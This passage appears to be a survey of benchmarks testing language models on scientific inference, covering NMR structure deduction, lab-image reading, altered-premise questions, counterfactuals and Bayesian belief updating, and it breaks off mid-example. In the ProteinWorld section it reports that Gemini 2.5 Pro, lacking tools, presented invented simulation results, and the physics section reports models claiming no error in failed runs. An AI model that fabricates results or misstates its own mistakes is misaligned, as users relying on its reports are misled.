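The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) takes its questions from research projects, whereas olympiad problems come from exams. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked panels of specialists to choose projects they cared about and split them into recurring tasks, called scenarios. For example, a project to find new ways of making the malaria drug artemisinin involves predicting the products of reactions and working out structures from spectra. The specialists wrote questions for each scenario or generated them from public databases, and a panel reviewed every question.

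The result is 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios:

| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

Most answers must match exactly, but numerical answers can have a tolerance and molecular structures earn partial credit. A field's score is the average of its scenario scores, so a scenario with five questions counts as much as one with 58. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, higher than any model's score in any SDE field. All these models date from 2025.

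Many of the scenarios are forward questions. In one, the model must decide whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, which sets four thresholds for drugs taken by mouth. Song and colleagues found that DeepSeek's ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.65 on this scenario and its reasoning model had an accuracy of 1.00. The rule is fixed and well known, so the gain came from applying it more carefully.

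SDE also scores models on eight whole projects. In each, the model proposes candidates, such as molecules or protein sequences, and a simulator or another program scores them. The model then changes or combines the best ones to make the next batch. Song and colleagues tested four models this way and scored the quality of what each found.

A model's scores on questions don't reliably predict its success on projects. The models did poorly on questions about transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the complex with the highest polarisability, out of 1.37 million, within 100 proposals. A program scored their proposals, so they could see which changes helped and improve without knowing why a change worked. These optimisation projects require only a good candidate, whereas discovery tasks in simulated worlds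 require the model to state a hidden rule.

### Inferring a molecule from its NMR spectrum

In Song and colleagues' chemistry scenarios, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it) but only 0.23 on deducing a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra.

A proton NMR spectrum records signals from a molecule's hydrogen atoms. The position of a signal, in parts per million (ppm), depends on what is near the hydrogens. Its area is proportional to how many hydrogens produce it. In simple cases, n hydrogens on neighbouring carbons split it into n + 1 lines. Two compounds with the formula C₄H₈O₂ show how these clues work together:

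| Signal | Ethyl acetate | Methyl propanoate |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines, 3 hydrogens | 1.3 ppm | 1.1 ppm |
| Four lines, 2 hydrogens | 4.1 ppm | 2.3 ppm |
| One line, 3 hydrogens | 2.0 ppm | 3.7 ppm |

In a forward question, a model predicts the NMR signals of methyl propanoate from its structure. In the inverse question, the model infers the structure from the molecular formula and the signals at 1.1, 2.3 and 3.7 ppm.

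Both compounds have the same numbers of lines and hydrogens, so a solver who looks only at the pattern may answer ethyl acetate, the more familiar of the two. The positions of the lines rule it out, because hydrogens on a carbon bonded to oxygen usually appear at around 3.5 to 4.5 ppm in compounds like these. The isolated CH₃ group, at 3.7 ppm, must therefore be attached to the oxygen, while the CH₂ group, at 2.3 ppm, is next to the carbonyl carbon.

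The SDE items are larger. One published example gives the formula C₁₃H₁₂OSe and the peak lists from proton NMR, carbon NMR and mass spectrometry. A three-hydrogen signal at 3.79 ppm indicates a methoxy group (OCH₃) on a benzene ring. Two signals of two hydrogens each, at 7.50 and 6.84 ppm, mean that the ring's two substituents are opposite each other. The other five hydrogens belong to a second ring. The selenium atom joins the rings, so the compound is 4-methoxyphenyl phenyl selenide. This compound is a common product in papers on selenium chemistry, so its peak list may be in a model's training data.

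### Why GPT-5 scored so much lower on NMR

The NMR items are inverse problems, but they also differ from the retrosynthesis items in how the model has to answer, and either could have made them hard.

The retrosynthesis questions are multiple-choice. In the published example, the target has an NH₂ group on a benzene ring, and the solver has to pick the poor choice among four possible last steps. Three of the options make an NH₂ group on a ring. The fourth links a CH₂ group to an NH group, but the target contains no CH₂ group, so a solver can find the answer by comparing the options with the target, without planning a synthesis. If all 48 questions have four options, correcting for blind guesses lowers GPT-5's score only from 0.85 to 0.80, but eliminating options may also have raised the score.

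For the NMR questions, the model has to write the whole structure as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes atoms and bonds. The score is the Tanimoto similarity between its answer and the right structure:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of distinct structural fragments in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. A correct structure scores 1. With commonly used fragment settings, ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate each have 14 fragments and share 7, so mistaking one for the other would still score 0.33. GPT-5's average of 0.23 across 31 questions means it got at most 7 exactly right, and fewer if its wrong answers received partial credit.

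Retrosynthesis is much harder without multiple-choice options. In SDE's retrosynthesis project, models had to write complete routes, and none outperformed traditional planning software. GPT-5 often wrote invalid SMILES strings, and the older GPT-4o did best among the models. The project is also harder because a complete route takes several steps. Even so, the results show that GPT-5's score of 0.85 on the multiple-choice version greatly overstates how well it can plan a synthesis.

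The input format is a less likely explanation. SDE supplies the peaks as text, after a chemist has picked them out of the spectrum. Zhao and colleagues tested how replacing an image with a written description affects scores, using twelve vision-capable models and 12 olympiad sub-questions that depended on an image. The models averaged 72.75% with the image, 71.73% with an accurate description and 49.85% with neither. In chemistry, they scored about 5 points higher with the image than with the description. The test was small and did not involve NMR, but a 5-point difference would explain little of a 62-point gap.

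Models may have scored higher on both scenarios because they saw some of the answers in training. Some of the retrosynthesis questions come from a public collection of reactions in US patents, and the NMR questions draw partly on published supplementary information. Without a measure of how often each source appeared in GPT-5's training data, the effect of exposure on the gap is unknown.

Results from other inverse tasks suggest that inference from spectra isn't always this hard. In ScienceArena, models earned 86.6% of the available points on chemistry questions about analysis and spectroscopy, compared with 71.8% on those about organic structures. These models were newer than GPT-5, and olympiad questions offer partial credit and often supply helpful context. Even so, the models' relative strength in spectroscopy would be surprising if inferring causes from evidence were the main obstacle.

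AI Scientists' Last Exam, a November 2026 benchmark, connects models to automated laboratories. One task is to infer a compound's pKa (the pH at which half its molecules have lost a hydrogen ion) from its spectra. *AI科学家的最后一关* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reports that the best model passed 12 of 18 attempts and the worst passed 2. Some failures came from inaccurate estimates and others from misjudging how many pKa values the compound had.

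The answer format therefore probably explains much of the gap between retrosynthesis and NMR. Having to work back from peaks to a structure still matters, because many structures share a formula and the solver has no list to choose from. A better test would offer four plausible structures for each of the same 31 sets of peaks. If GPT-5 then scored near 0.85, the main difficulty would be finding or writing the structure. If it still scored far below that, the difficulty would be weighing the spectral evidence.

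### Reading gels, plates and microscope images

SDE's NMR questions present the spectrum as a clean list of peaks, whereas OpenAI's BioBasicsBench uses raw data from 100 routine tasks in a biology laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work.

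OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, built the tasks from real experiments. DeepTech深科技 reports that they include images of gels and plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images, and instrument readings. The model has to read the data, notice mistakes and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

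In one task, GPT-6 Astra interpreted a test that copies DNA from bacterial colonies and separates the copies by length on a gel. The model correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, so it selected the wrong colony. In another task, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots as colonies. These errors partly cancelled out, so its total, which was about 12% too high, understates how many mistakes it made.

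Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a version of a benchmark by the company Handshake AI, contains 161 questions about scientific images and the evidence in them. Models can run code to enlarge, crop or measure the images. A model passes a question only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. At launch in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 103 questions (64%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 101 (63%).

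Requiring three correct answers lowers scores considerably. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only 51%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored 45% because it was less consistent. Consistency matters in laboratory work because researchers can't rely on an interpretation that changes each time.

In one task, models must estimate the molecular weight of protein spot 22 on a gel. Smaller proteins generally travel further through a gel, and reference proteins of known weight provide the scale. The expected answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale and calculated a weight of 48.7 kDa for the faint spot.

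Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70 kDa. Its rule for converting position into weight was sound, but it seems to have measured the position of the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the spot. By Claude's calculation, the label was at 53 kDa, 13 pixels from the spot in an image 409 pixels high.

These tasks test whether a model can interpret existing data. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, instead tests whether an agent can decide what a laboratory should do next. Its 20 tasks are built from drug-discovery and genomics records. In each task, the agent sees the records available at the time of a real decision, but not how the laboratory interpreted them or what it decided. The agent's answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual choice. With one attempt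 per task, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Using one-sentence hints, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents already had the relevant knowledge but had difficulty working out which part of it mattered. The marking also counts the laboratory's choice as the right one, so an agent could lose points for proposing a different but equally informative experiment.

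## Questions with altered facts or laws

The expert problems and laboratory tasks described so far concern the real world, so what a model learned in training usually helps it. An altered-premise question changes a familiar fact or law so that the memorized answer is wrong. For example, if a question states that gravity weakens with the 1.5 power of distance, a model that applies the inverse-square law will answer incorrectly.

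Researchers often call such items counterfactual, but they use the word in two senses. In the looser sense, the item is a forward question: it states a change to the world, and the model works out what follows. In the stricter sense, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the item describes something that happened and asks what would have happened in that same case if one thing had been different. This contains an inverse question, because the solver has to infer hidden facts about the case before changing anything.

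### Deduction from a stated change

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models already did well and changed one convention in each. Models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, run Python programs that count list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The method stays the same, so a model with a general skill should do about equally well on both versions.

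In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the answer is 100. The first column, 7 + 2, makes "10", so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and the next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes "10". When told to reason step by step, the GPT-4 of March 2023 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It seemed to interpret the instruction correctly, since it could name the next number after a given one in base 9 90% of the time. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score to 88.4%, so it could do most of the sums, but much less reliably without examples.

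These scores are out of date, since the other models tested were GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, but the test design has outlasted them. Wu and colleagues also cautioned against treating the "Reasoning or Reciting" of their title as an either-or choice. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over.

### Matching the factual and fictitious versions

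A benchmark can also change the facts and keep the rules the same. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They turned the articles into templates and filled each one with ten sets of invented names, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules keep the results coherent. For example, events must stay in order, and if the original has 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the invented figures must also add up.

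The shared templates matter because a drop in score can have many causes. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions about real people and 80% on questions about invented ones. If the two sets use different documents, the second may have longer texts or harder questions. Tighidet and colleagues make this criticism of CofCa, an earlier benchmark that drew its factual and fictitious questions from separate sets. With a shared template, both versions require the same steps, and researchers can compare each question with its fictitious copies.

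All nine models did worse on fictitious documents. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose answers change with the invented details. Look-up questions have answers stated in the text, while reasoning questions require inference, such as arithmetic or working with dates.

| Model | All questions, factual | All questions, fictitious | Drop on reasoning questions | Drop on look-up questions |
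|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 3.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points | 1.9 points |

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions were the real-world answers, so familiarity must help in some less direct way.

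Familiarity may not always help with reasoning itself. gpt-oss-120b lost almost as much on look-up questions, which only require finding a phrase and repeating it, as on reasoning questions, so part of its loss may come from difficulty with invented names in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than half as much on look-up questions as on reasoning questions, which is better evidence that familiarity aided its reasoning, although the margins of error overlap.

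Another experiment does suggest that memory affects accuracy. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of invented details in a document, accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it rose to 100%. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Models seem to do worse on half-altered documents because these contain false statements about entities the models still recognise.

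### Open questions about altered worlds

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A model could defend many different answers to such a question, so there is no reference answer, and Wang, Du and colleagues graded the explanations instead of the conclusions. They selected the questions from 611 candidates taken from public sources such as the *xkcd What If* site and an alternate-history forum. Of the 220, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 mix the two.

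GPT-5.4 gives each answer a process score and a rubric score. For the process score, it breaks the answer into claims and draws a graph of the links between them, such as an arrow from "no smartphones" to "slower growth of the mobile internet". It then checks whether the answer states each causal link in the direction shown. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, including the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, so an answer with 7 of 10 links supported and an average rubric mark of 6 would get 65.

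GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.3. GLM-5.1 scored lowest of the six models, with 52.0. Every model had a higher process score on science and technology than on history and society. All six are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common fault for every model. Departing from the stated premise, the fault most relevant to altered-premise items, affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and between 30% and 39% of those from each of the other models.

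The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether they are true. An answer that explained step by step how a world without smartphones would have twice the rainfall could score well, and only grading against the rubric could reveal the mistake. The judge also belongs to the same family as the winning model, though its final scores tracked human ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.94 between human graders. Recall is harder to rule out, because people have already answered many of these questions online.

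### Counterfactuals about a particular case

Pearl's kind of counterfactual starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that each calculate one variable from its causes and background factors. In the equation Y = 2X + U, for example, Y could be a plant's growth in centimetres, X the number of doses of fertiliser, and U everything else that affects this plant, such as soil and light. The plant received one dose and grew 5 cm. How much would it have grown without fertiliser?

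1. **Abduction** infers the background from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. **Action** sets X to 0 and leaves everything else alone, including U.
3. **Prediction** runs the equation again: Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The answer is 3 cm. U is a latent variable because it helped produce the observed growth but nobody measured it. Abduction is the step that infers it. If U averages 1 across all plants, a solver who skips this step would predict 1 cm, which is right for an unfertilised plant picked at random but not for this one, which evidently had good soil or plenty of light.

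*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula, following Pearl. Write Y₀(u) for the value of Y when the background is u and X is set to 0. Then

p(Y₀ = y | evidence) = ∫ 1{Y₀(u) = y} p(u | evidence) du

The term 1{Y₀(u) = y} is 1 for backgrounds u that would lead to the outcome y and 0 for all others, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the backgrounds that would lead to y. It has the same form as the earlier formula for prediction, with u as the latent variable z.

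In the plant example, the evidence leaves only one possible background, but often it leaves several. Suppose that Y is the remainder when X × U is divided by 4, and that U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If X = 2 gave Y = 2, then U was either 1 or 3. If X had been 1 instead, Y would have been 1 or 3, each with probability one half. Without the evidence, all four remainders would be equally likely.

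When a question changes a fact or law, the background circumstances must stay the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two simulated versions of an event may each look plausible but still make a bad comparison, because they differ in hidden circumstances as well as in the decision being studied.

### Hiding or revealing the background

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many tests called counterfactual need no abduction. They cite Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums, where the prompt states the base, so the solver only has to calculate. To measure what abduction adds, they wrote pairs of items that differ only in whether the question reveals the hidden value.

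In one pair, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88, and the solver must find the cost of eleven. The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays cost $643.28 after the discount, plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78 in total. The easier version states the 50-cent fee, so the solver can ignore the first bill.

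On such word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the hidden value revealed and 68.6% without it. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. Vashishtha and colleagues made similar pairs from short computer programs with a hidden input and reported that accuracy dropped by 25% to 40% for models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Besides requiring abduction, the hidden version takes more arithmetic, and in some programs several hidden values fit the evidence, so a model must list every possible output to get full marks. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore had o4-mini grade the models' reasoning as well. They found that larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but did not plan better. However, their rubric gives a low planning mark to a model that tries each possible hidden value in turn, which is a clumsy but valid method. The answer checker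 in *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) finds every hidden value that fits the observations and runs the change on each. A model that performed abduction correctly can therefore get a low planning mark.

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Jin, Chen and colleagues, covers Pearl's three levels of causal question: what an observation suggests, what an action would cause, and what would have happened otherwise. According to Vashishtha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, its questions come from synthetic causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The model is given the variables, the causal structure and the outcome in question, and answers yes or no.

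CLadder doesn't require a model to discover what causes what. Its counterfactual items resemble a problem in which the solver knows how fertiliser affects plant growth but not the circumstances of the particular plant. There are two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Vashishtha and colleagues say that some items require formal tools such as do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of actions from observed data. The score doesn't distinguish between wrong answers caused by a misread graph, the wrong method and an arithmetic error.

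### Inducing the law of a parallel world

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) describes 10 to 12 events in everyday language and asks the model for the fewest rules that explain them all. The events follow an altered physical law that the prompt never states, and the model may not use words such as "mass", "acceleration" or "Newton". In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at its full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. NewtonBench also hides altered laws, but its models work from numerical measurements.

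The test has four stages. Each runs in a new session, where the model sees only its own written output from earlier stages.

1. **Induction:** the model proposes rules that explain the events.
2. **Formulation:** it rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. **Prediction:** it uses the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. **Review:** it looks for mistakes in its earlier work.

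Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds. To pass overall, a run must pass the first three stages. In the first two worlds, its rules must also be concise and well organised. The two middle columns of results are counted from the individual runs.

| World | Law | Passed induction | Passed stages 1–3 | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force sets speed, not acceleration | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
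| Aristotelian | Bodies seek their natural place, and heavier ones fall faster | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measured quantity shrinks by 1% per second | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The overall rates understate how well the models found laws. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 passed every stage in all five runs, but three of its rule sets were too untidy. Claude Opus 4.7 also induced the rules every time, but in two runs it lost or distorted one while rewriting them.

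Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the induction stage in only one of five runs in the F = mv world. Zhang attributes the four failures to a return to the familiar F = ma. Yet in three of those four runs, Gemini went on to make correct predictions for the F = mv world, which would be surprising if it were relying on F = ma. A single missing condition or banned word is enough to fail the induction stage, so Gemini may have largely found the law in some of the failed runs.

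Decay World is harder because a single rate governs a spring, a cooling cup, a spinning top and an orbiting marble. Models often described each decline but missed that the rate was the same. In the prediction stage, all 60 of their numerical answers changed in the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang traces most of these errors to standard physics, in which energy is the quantity lost. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If the amplitude itself shrinks by 1% per second, a 10 cm swing falls to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing is still about 6 cm. None of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world contained this kind of error.

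The review stage caught few mistakes. In 22 of the 30 runs that had failed an earlier stage, the model reported that it had made no error.

Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, and some worlds exclude recall better than others. Aristotle's physics is in many textbooks, so a model might recognise it from the descriptions instead of inducing it. Zhang chose it because textbooks present it as wrong, so a model has to avoid correcting it. Since both effects are possible, a pass in Decay World would have been stronger evidence of induction than a pass in the Aristotelian world.

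### Are altered items simply harder?

A lower score on altered items is evidence that a model relies on memory only if those items are otherwise as difficult as the originals. Wu and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer than in base 10. Their check that models understood the instructions doesn't answer the objection, since a model can pass the check and still make more errors on harder sums.

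GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 but only 56.5% in base 11. Difficulty alone would predict the opposite order, because base 16 adds six unfamiliar digits and base 11 adds only one. However, programmers use base 16 all the time, while hardly anyone uses base 11.

An even better test makes the altered version easier than the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the question only requires counting the days.

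| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

People found the altered riddles easier, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

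The altered riddles still include the question of how the situation is possible, which hints at a trick, but people read the same wording and mostly ignored the hint. The larger limitation is that all nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran without extended reasoning, which might have let them check their initial answers and correct more of these mistakes.

MemoReason addresses the objection in another way, using matched templates that keep the steps of each problem the same. SciGame uses paired environments to separate prior knowledge from experimental evidence. Matching removes differences in length and structure, but invented names are still harder to handle than familiar ones, which is why MemoReason's half-altered documents are useful evidence.

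In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to separate how well a model handles changes from its general accuracy. The model answers a question, answers it again with a changed premise, then answers a third time after another change restores the original premise. Its first and third answers should match, even if both are wrong. But a model that ignored both changes would also pass, so the method alone can't show that the model reasoned from the changed premise.

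Zhang's test does not include a world with real physics for comparison. Models might have failed Decay World just as often if it had followed real physics, since they would still have had to find one rule behind four kinds of motion and cooling and then calculate with it. The errors that match standard physics are better evidence of interference from memory than the overall failure rate. Testing models on a world with familiar laws, with the same four stages and the same ban on technical words, would show how much of the failure rate comes from the altered law.

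## Generated tasks with a known correct inference

If researchers generate the data themselves, they can calculate how much each observation should change a model's beliefs. An altered law can't show this, only whether the model relies on the evidence or its memory. To generate the data, researchers choose a prior, draw a hidden value from it and produce observations by a known rule. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate value after the evidence, which they can compare with the model's beliefs after every observation. They can then detect lucky guesses and give credit for sound inferences from misleading evidence.

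### Seven heads in ten flips

Samanta and colleagues based BayesBench on a psychology experiment from the 1960s, in which people watched chips being drawn from one of two bags and estimated which bag they came from. The simplest of BayesBench's four environments uses a coin instead of bags. The latent variable is θ, the coin's probability of landing heads, and the model has to predict the next flip as up to 100 results come in.

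Suppose that 7 of the first 10 flips are heads. The reference calculation uses a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood:

p(θ | 7 heads, 3 tails) ∝ θ⁷(1 − θ)³

The mean of this distribution is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is 8/12, or about 0.667. The uniform prior has the same effect as two extra flips, one head and one tail, so the mean is slightly closer to 0.5 than the observed 0.7 is. The posterior mean is also the correct probability of heads on the next flip.

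The researchers measure a model's belief by labelling heads A and tails B and recording the probability it assigns to each letter as the next word. Models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers swap the labels, ask again and average the results. If a model gives heads 0.75 as option A and 0.55 as option B, its estimate is 0.65, and its preference for A shifted each result by 0.10. A question with five options needs five rotated versions, so that each option takes each position once. Averaging cancels the bias exactly only if each position adds the same amount to any option placed there.

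The seven models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually moved in the right direction. The larger ones distinguished more clearly between coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But small models often stayed too close to 0.5, and large ones often overshot towards 0 or 1.

Some of these errors may come from the question. The prompt describes the bias as unknown but doesn't specify that all biases are equally likely. A model with a prior that favors nearly fair coins, worth ten heads and ten tails, should answer 17/30, or 0.57, after the same ten flips. The choice of prior explains less of the error as flips accumulate. After 75 heads in 100 flips, this prior gives 0.71 and a uniform prior gives 0.75. The overshooting is harder to interpret. "Predict the next flip" can be a request for the likelier side, which is heads whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, so a model that puts 95% on "heads"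 may be expressing confidence in that answer rather than estimating the bias.

The number of flips per message also affects the error, though it doesn't change the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 3B had an average error of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message and 15.3 with ten.

### From a user's type to a film rating

In BayesBench's recommender environment, the latent variable is a film viewer's type. Samanta and colleagues derived four types from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings. They correspond roughly to fans of dark thrillers, family films, blockbusters and art-house cinema. The model receives each type's average ratings for 50 films, then one viewer's ratings of those films. It has to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film, from one to five stars. Labels such as "Item_14" replace the titles, so knowledge of cinema doesn't help.

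The model gives a probability for every option, which the researchers compare with the correct distribution using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_model(k) − p_Bayes(k)|

The sum runs over the options k. The distance is the amount of probability that must be moved between options to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. It can't be used to score beliefs about the bias in the coin test, because the model gives a single probability of heads instead of a distribution over biases. That test is scored by the absolute difference between the model's answer and the posterior mean, so an answer of 0.9 after seven heads in ten flips is off by 0.23.

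| Model | TVD for the user's type | TVD for the film rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The largest models came closest to the correct beliefs about the user's type but were among the furthest from the correct rating forecast. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden structure without reliably using it to predict. When the rating question included the user type that the model had judged most likely, some models improved modestly.

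The distances probably overstate this failure. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%. A uniform guess of 20% for each rating has a distance of 0.25, while putting 100% on four stars, the most likely rating, has a distance of 0.60. Larger models could therefore score worse just by concentrating their probability on one rating.

The Bayesian reference also uses more information than the models are given. It uses each type's full distribution of ratings, including those for the film in question. The prompt gives only averages and leaves that film out of the four profiles so that a model can't look up the answer. Even a model that has identified the type has to estimate from coded genre labels how that type would rate the film.

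### Disputes and symptoms

BayesBench's other two environments use ordinary language, for which nobody can calculate an exact posterior. The social-judgment environment takes 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and the model predicts the top-voted verdict. In some runs a second language model plays the poster, who may be neutral, self-blaming or defensive. The facts stay the same, so the poster's manner shouldn't change the verdict, and it had no significant effect. But models that talked with the poster gave a lower probability of fault than models that read the same facts as plain text. The difference was greatest early on, and for larger models it shrank as more facts came out.

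In the medical triage environment, a simulated patient may describe symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on a self-diagnosis. By mid-conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat as evidence accumulated. Even with accurate patients, models rated between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as "emergency", depending on the model. Researchers can use each case's urgency label to measure the final error, but not to determine how worried a careful reader should have been after the third symptom.

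*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses an unrelated benchmark, also called BayesBench, to test how models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations from text and images.

### What reasoning and code add

Samanta and colleagues inferred their models' beliefs from single-letter answers, given without written reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much reasoning helps. In its ProteinWorld tasks, a model must identify one of eight invented protein classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt supplies the prior and every probability distribution needed to calculate the posterior.

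Without reasoning, all five models tested gave probabilities that were far from the exact posterior. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B, which has less than half as many parameters as the largest model in BayesBench, matched the program. The BayesBench results are therefore good evidence about how older models of up to 70 billion parameters perform without reasoning, but weak evidence about stronger models that can reason.

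A harder version involves an integral with no exact formula. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to use a simulation but reported invented results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

ProteinWorld doesn't test whether a model can judge for itself how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, which requires such judgements, and compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own probabilities. Reasoning helped in this game too, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

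### Reverse-engineering a black box

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked models to work out the hidden rule of a "black box" from its inputs and outputs. They used three kinds of rule: short programs that transform lists, formal languages that allow only certain strings of letters, and an economic utility function. The utility function scores a basket of goods:

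U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i, aᵢ is its weight, and r controls how easily one good can substitute for another. The weights and r are hidden from the model, which is given only pairs of baskets and which basket in each pair has the higher utility.

In one failed case, the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and r was 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r = 0.5, and described this as the best fit to the data. The first comparison in its prompt contradicts it:

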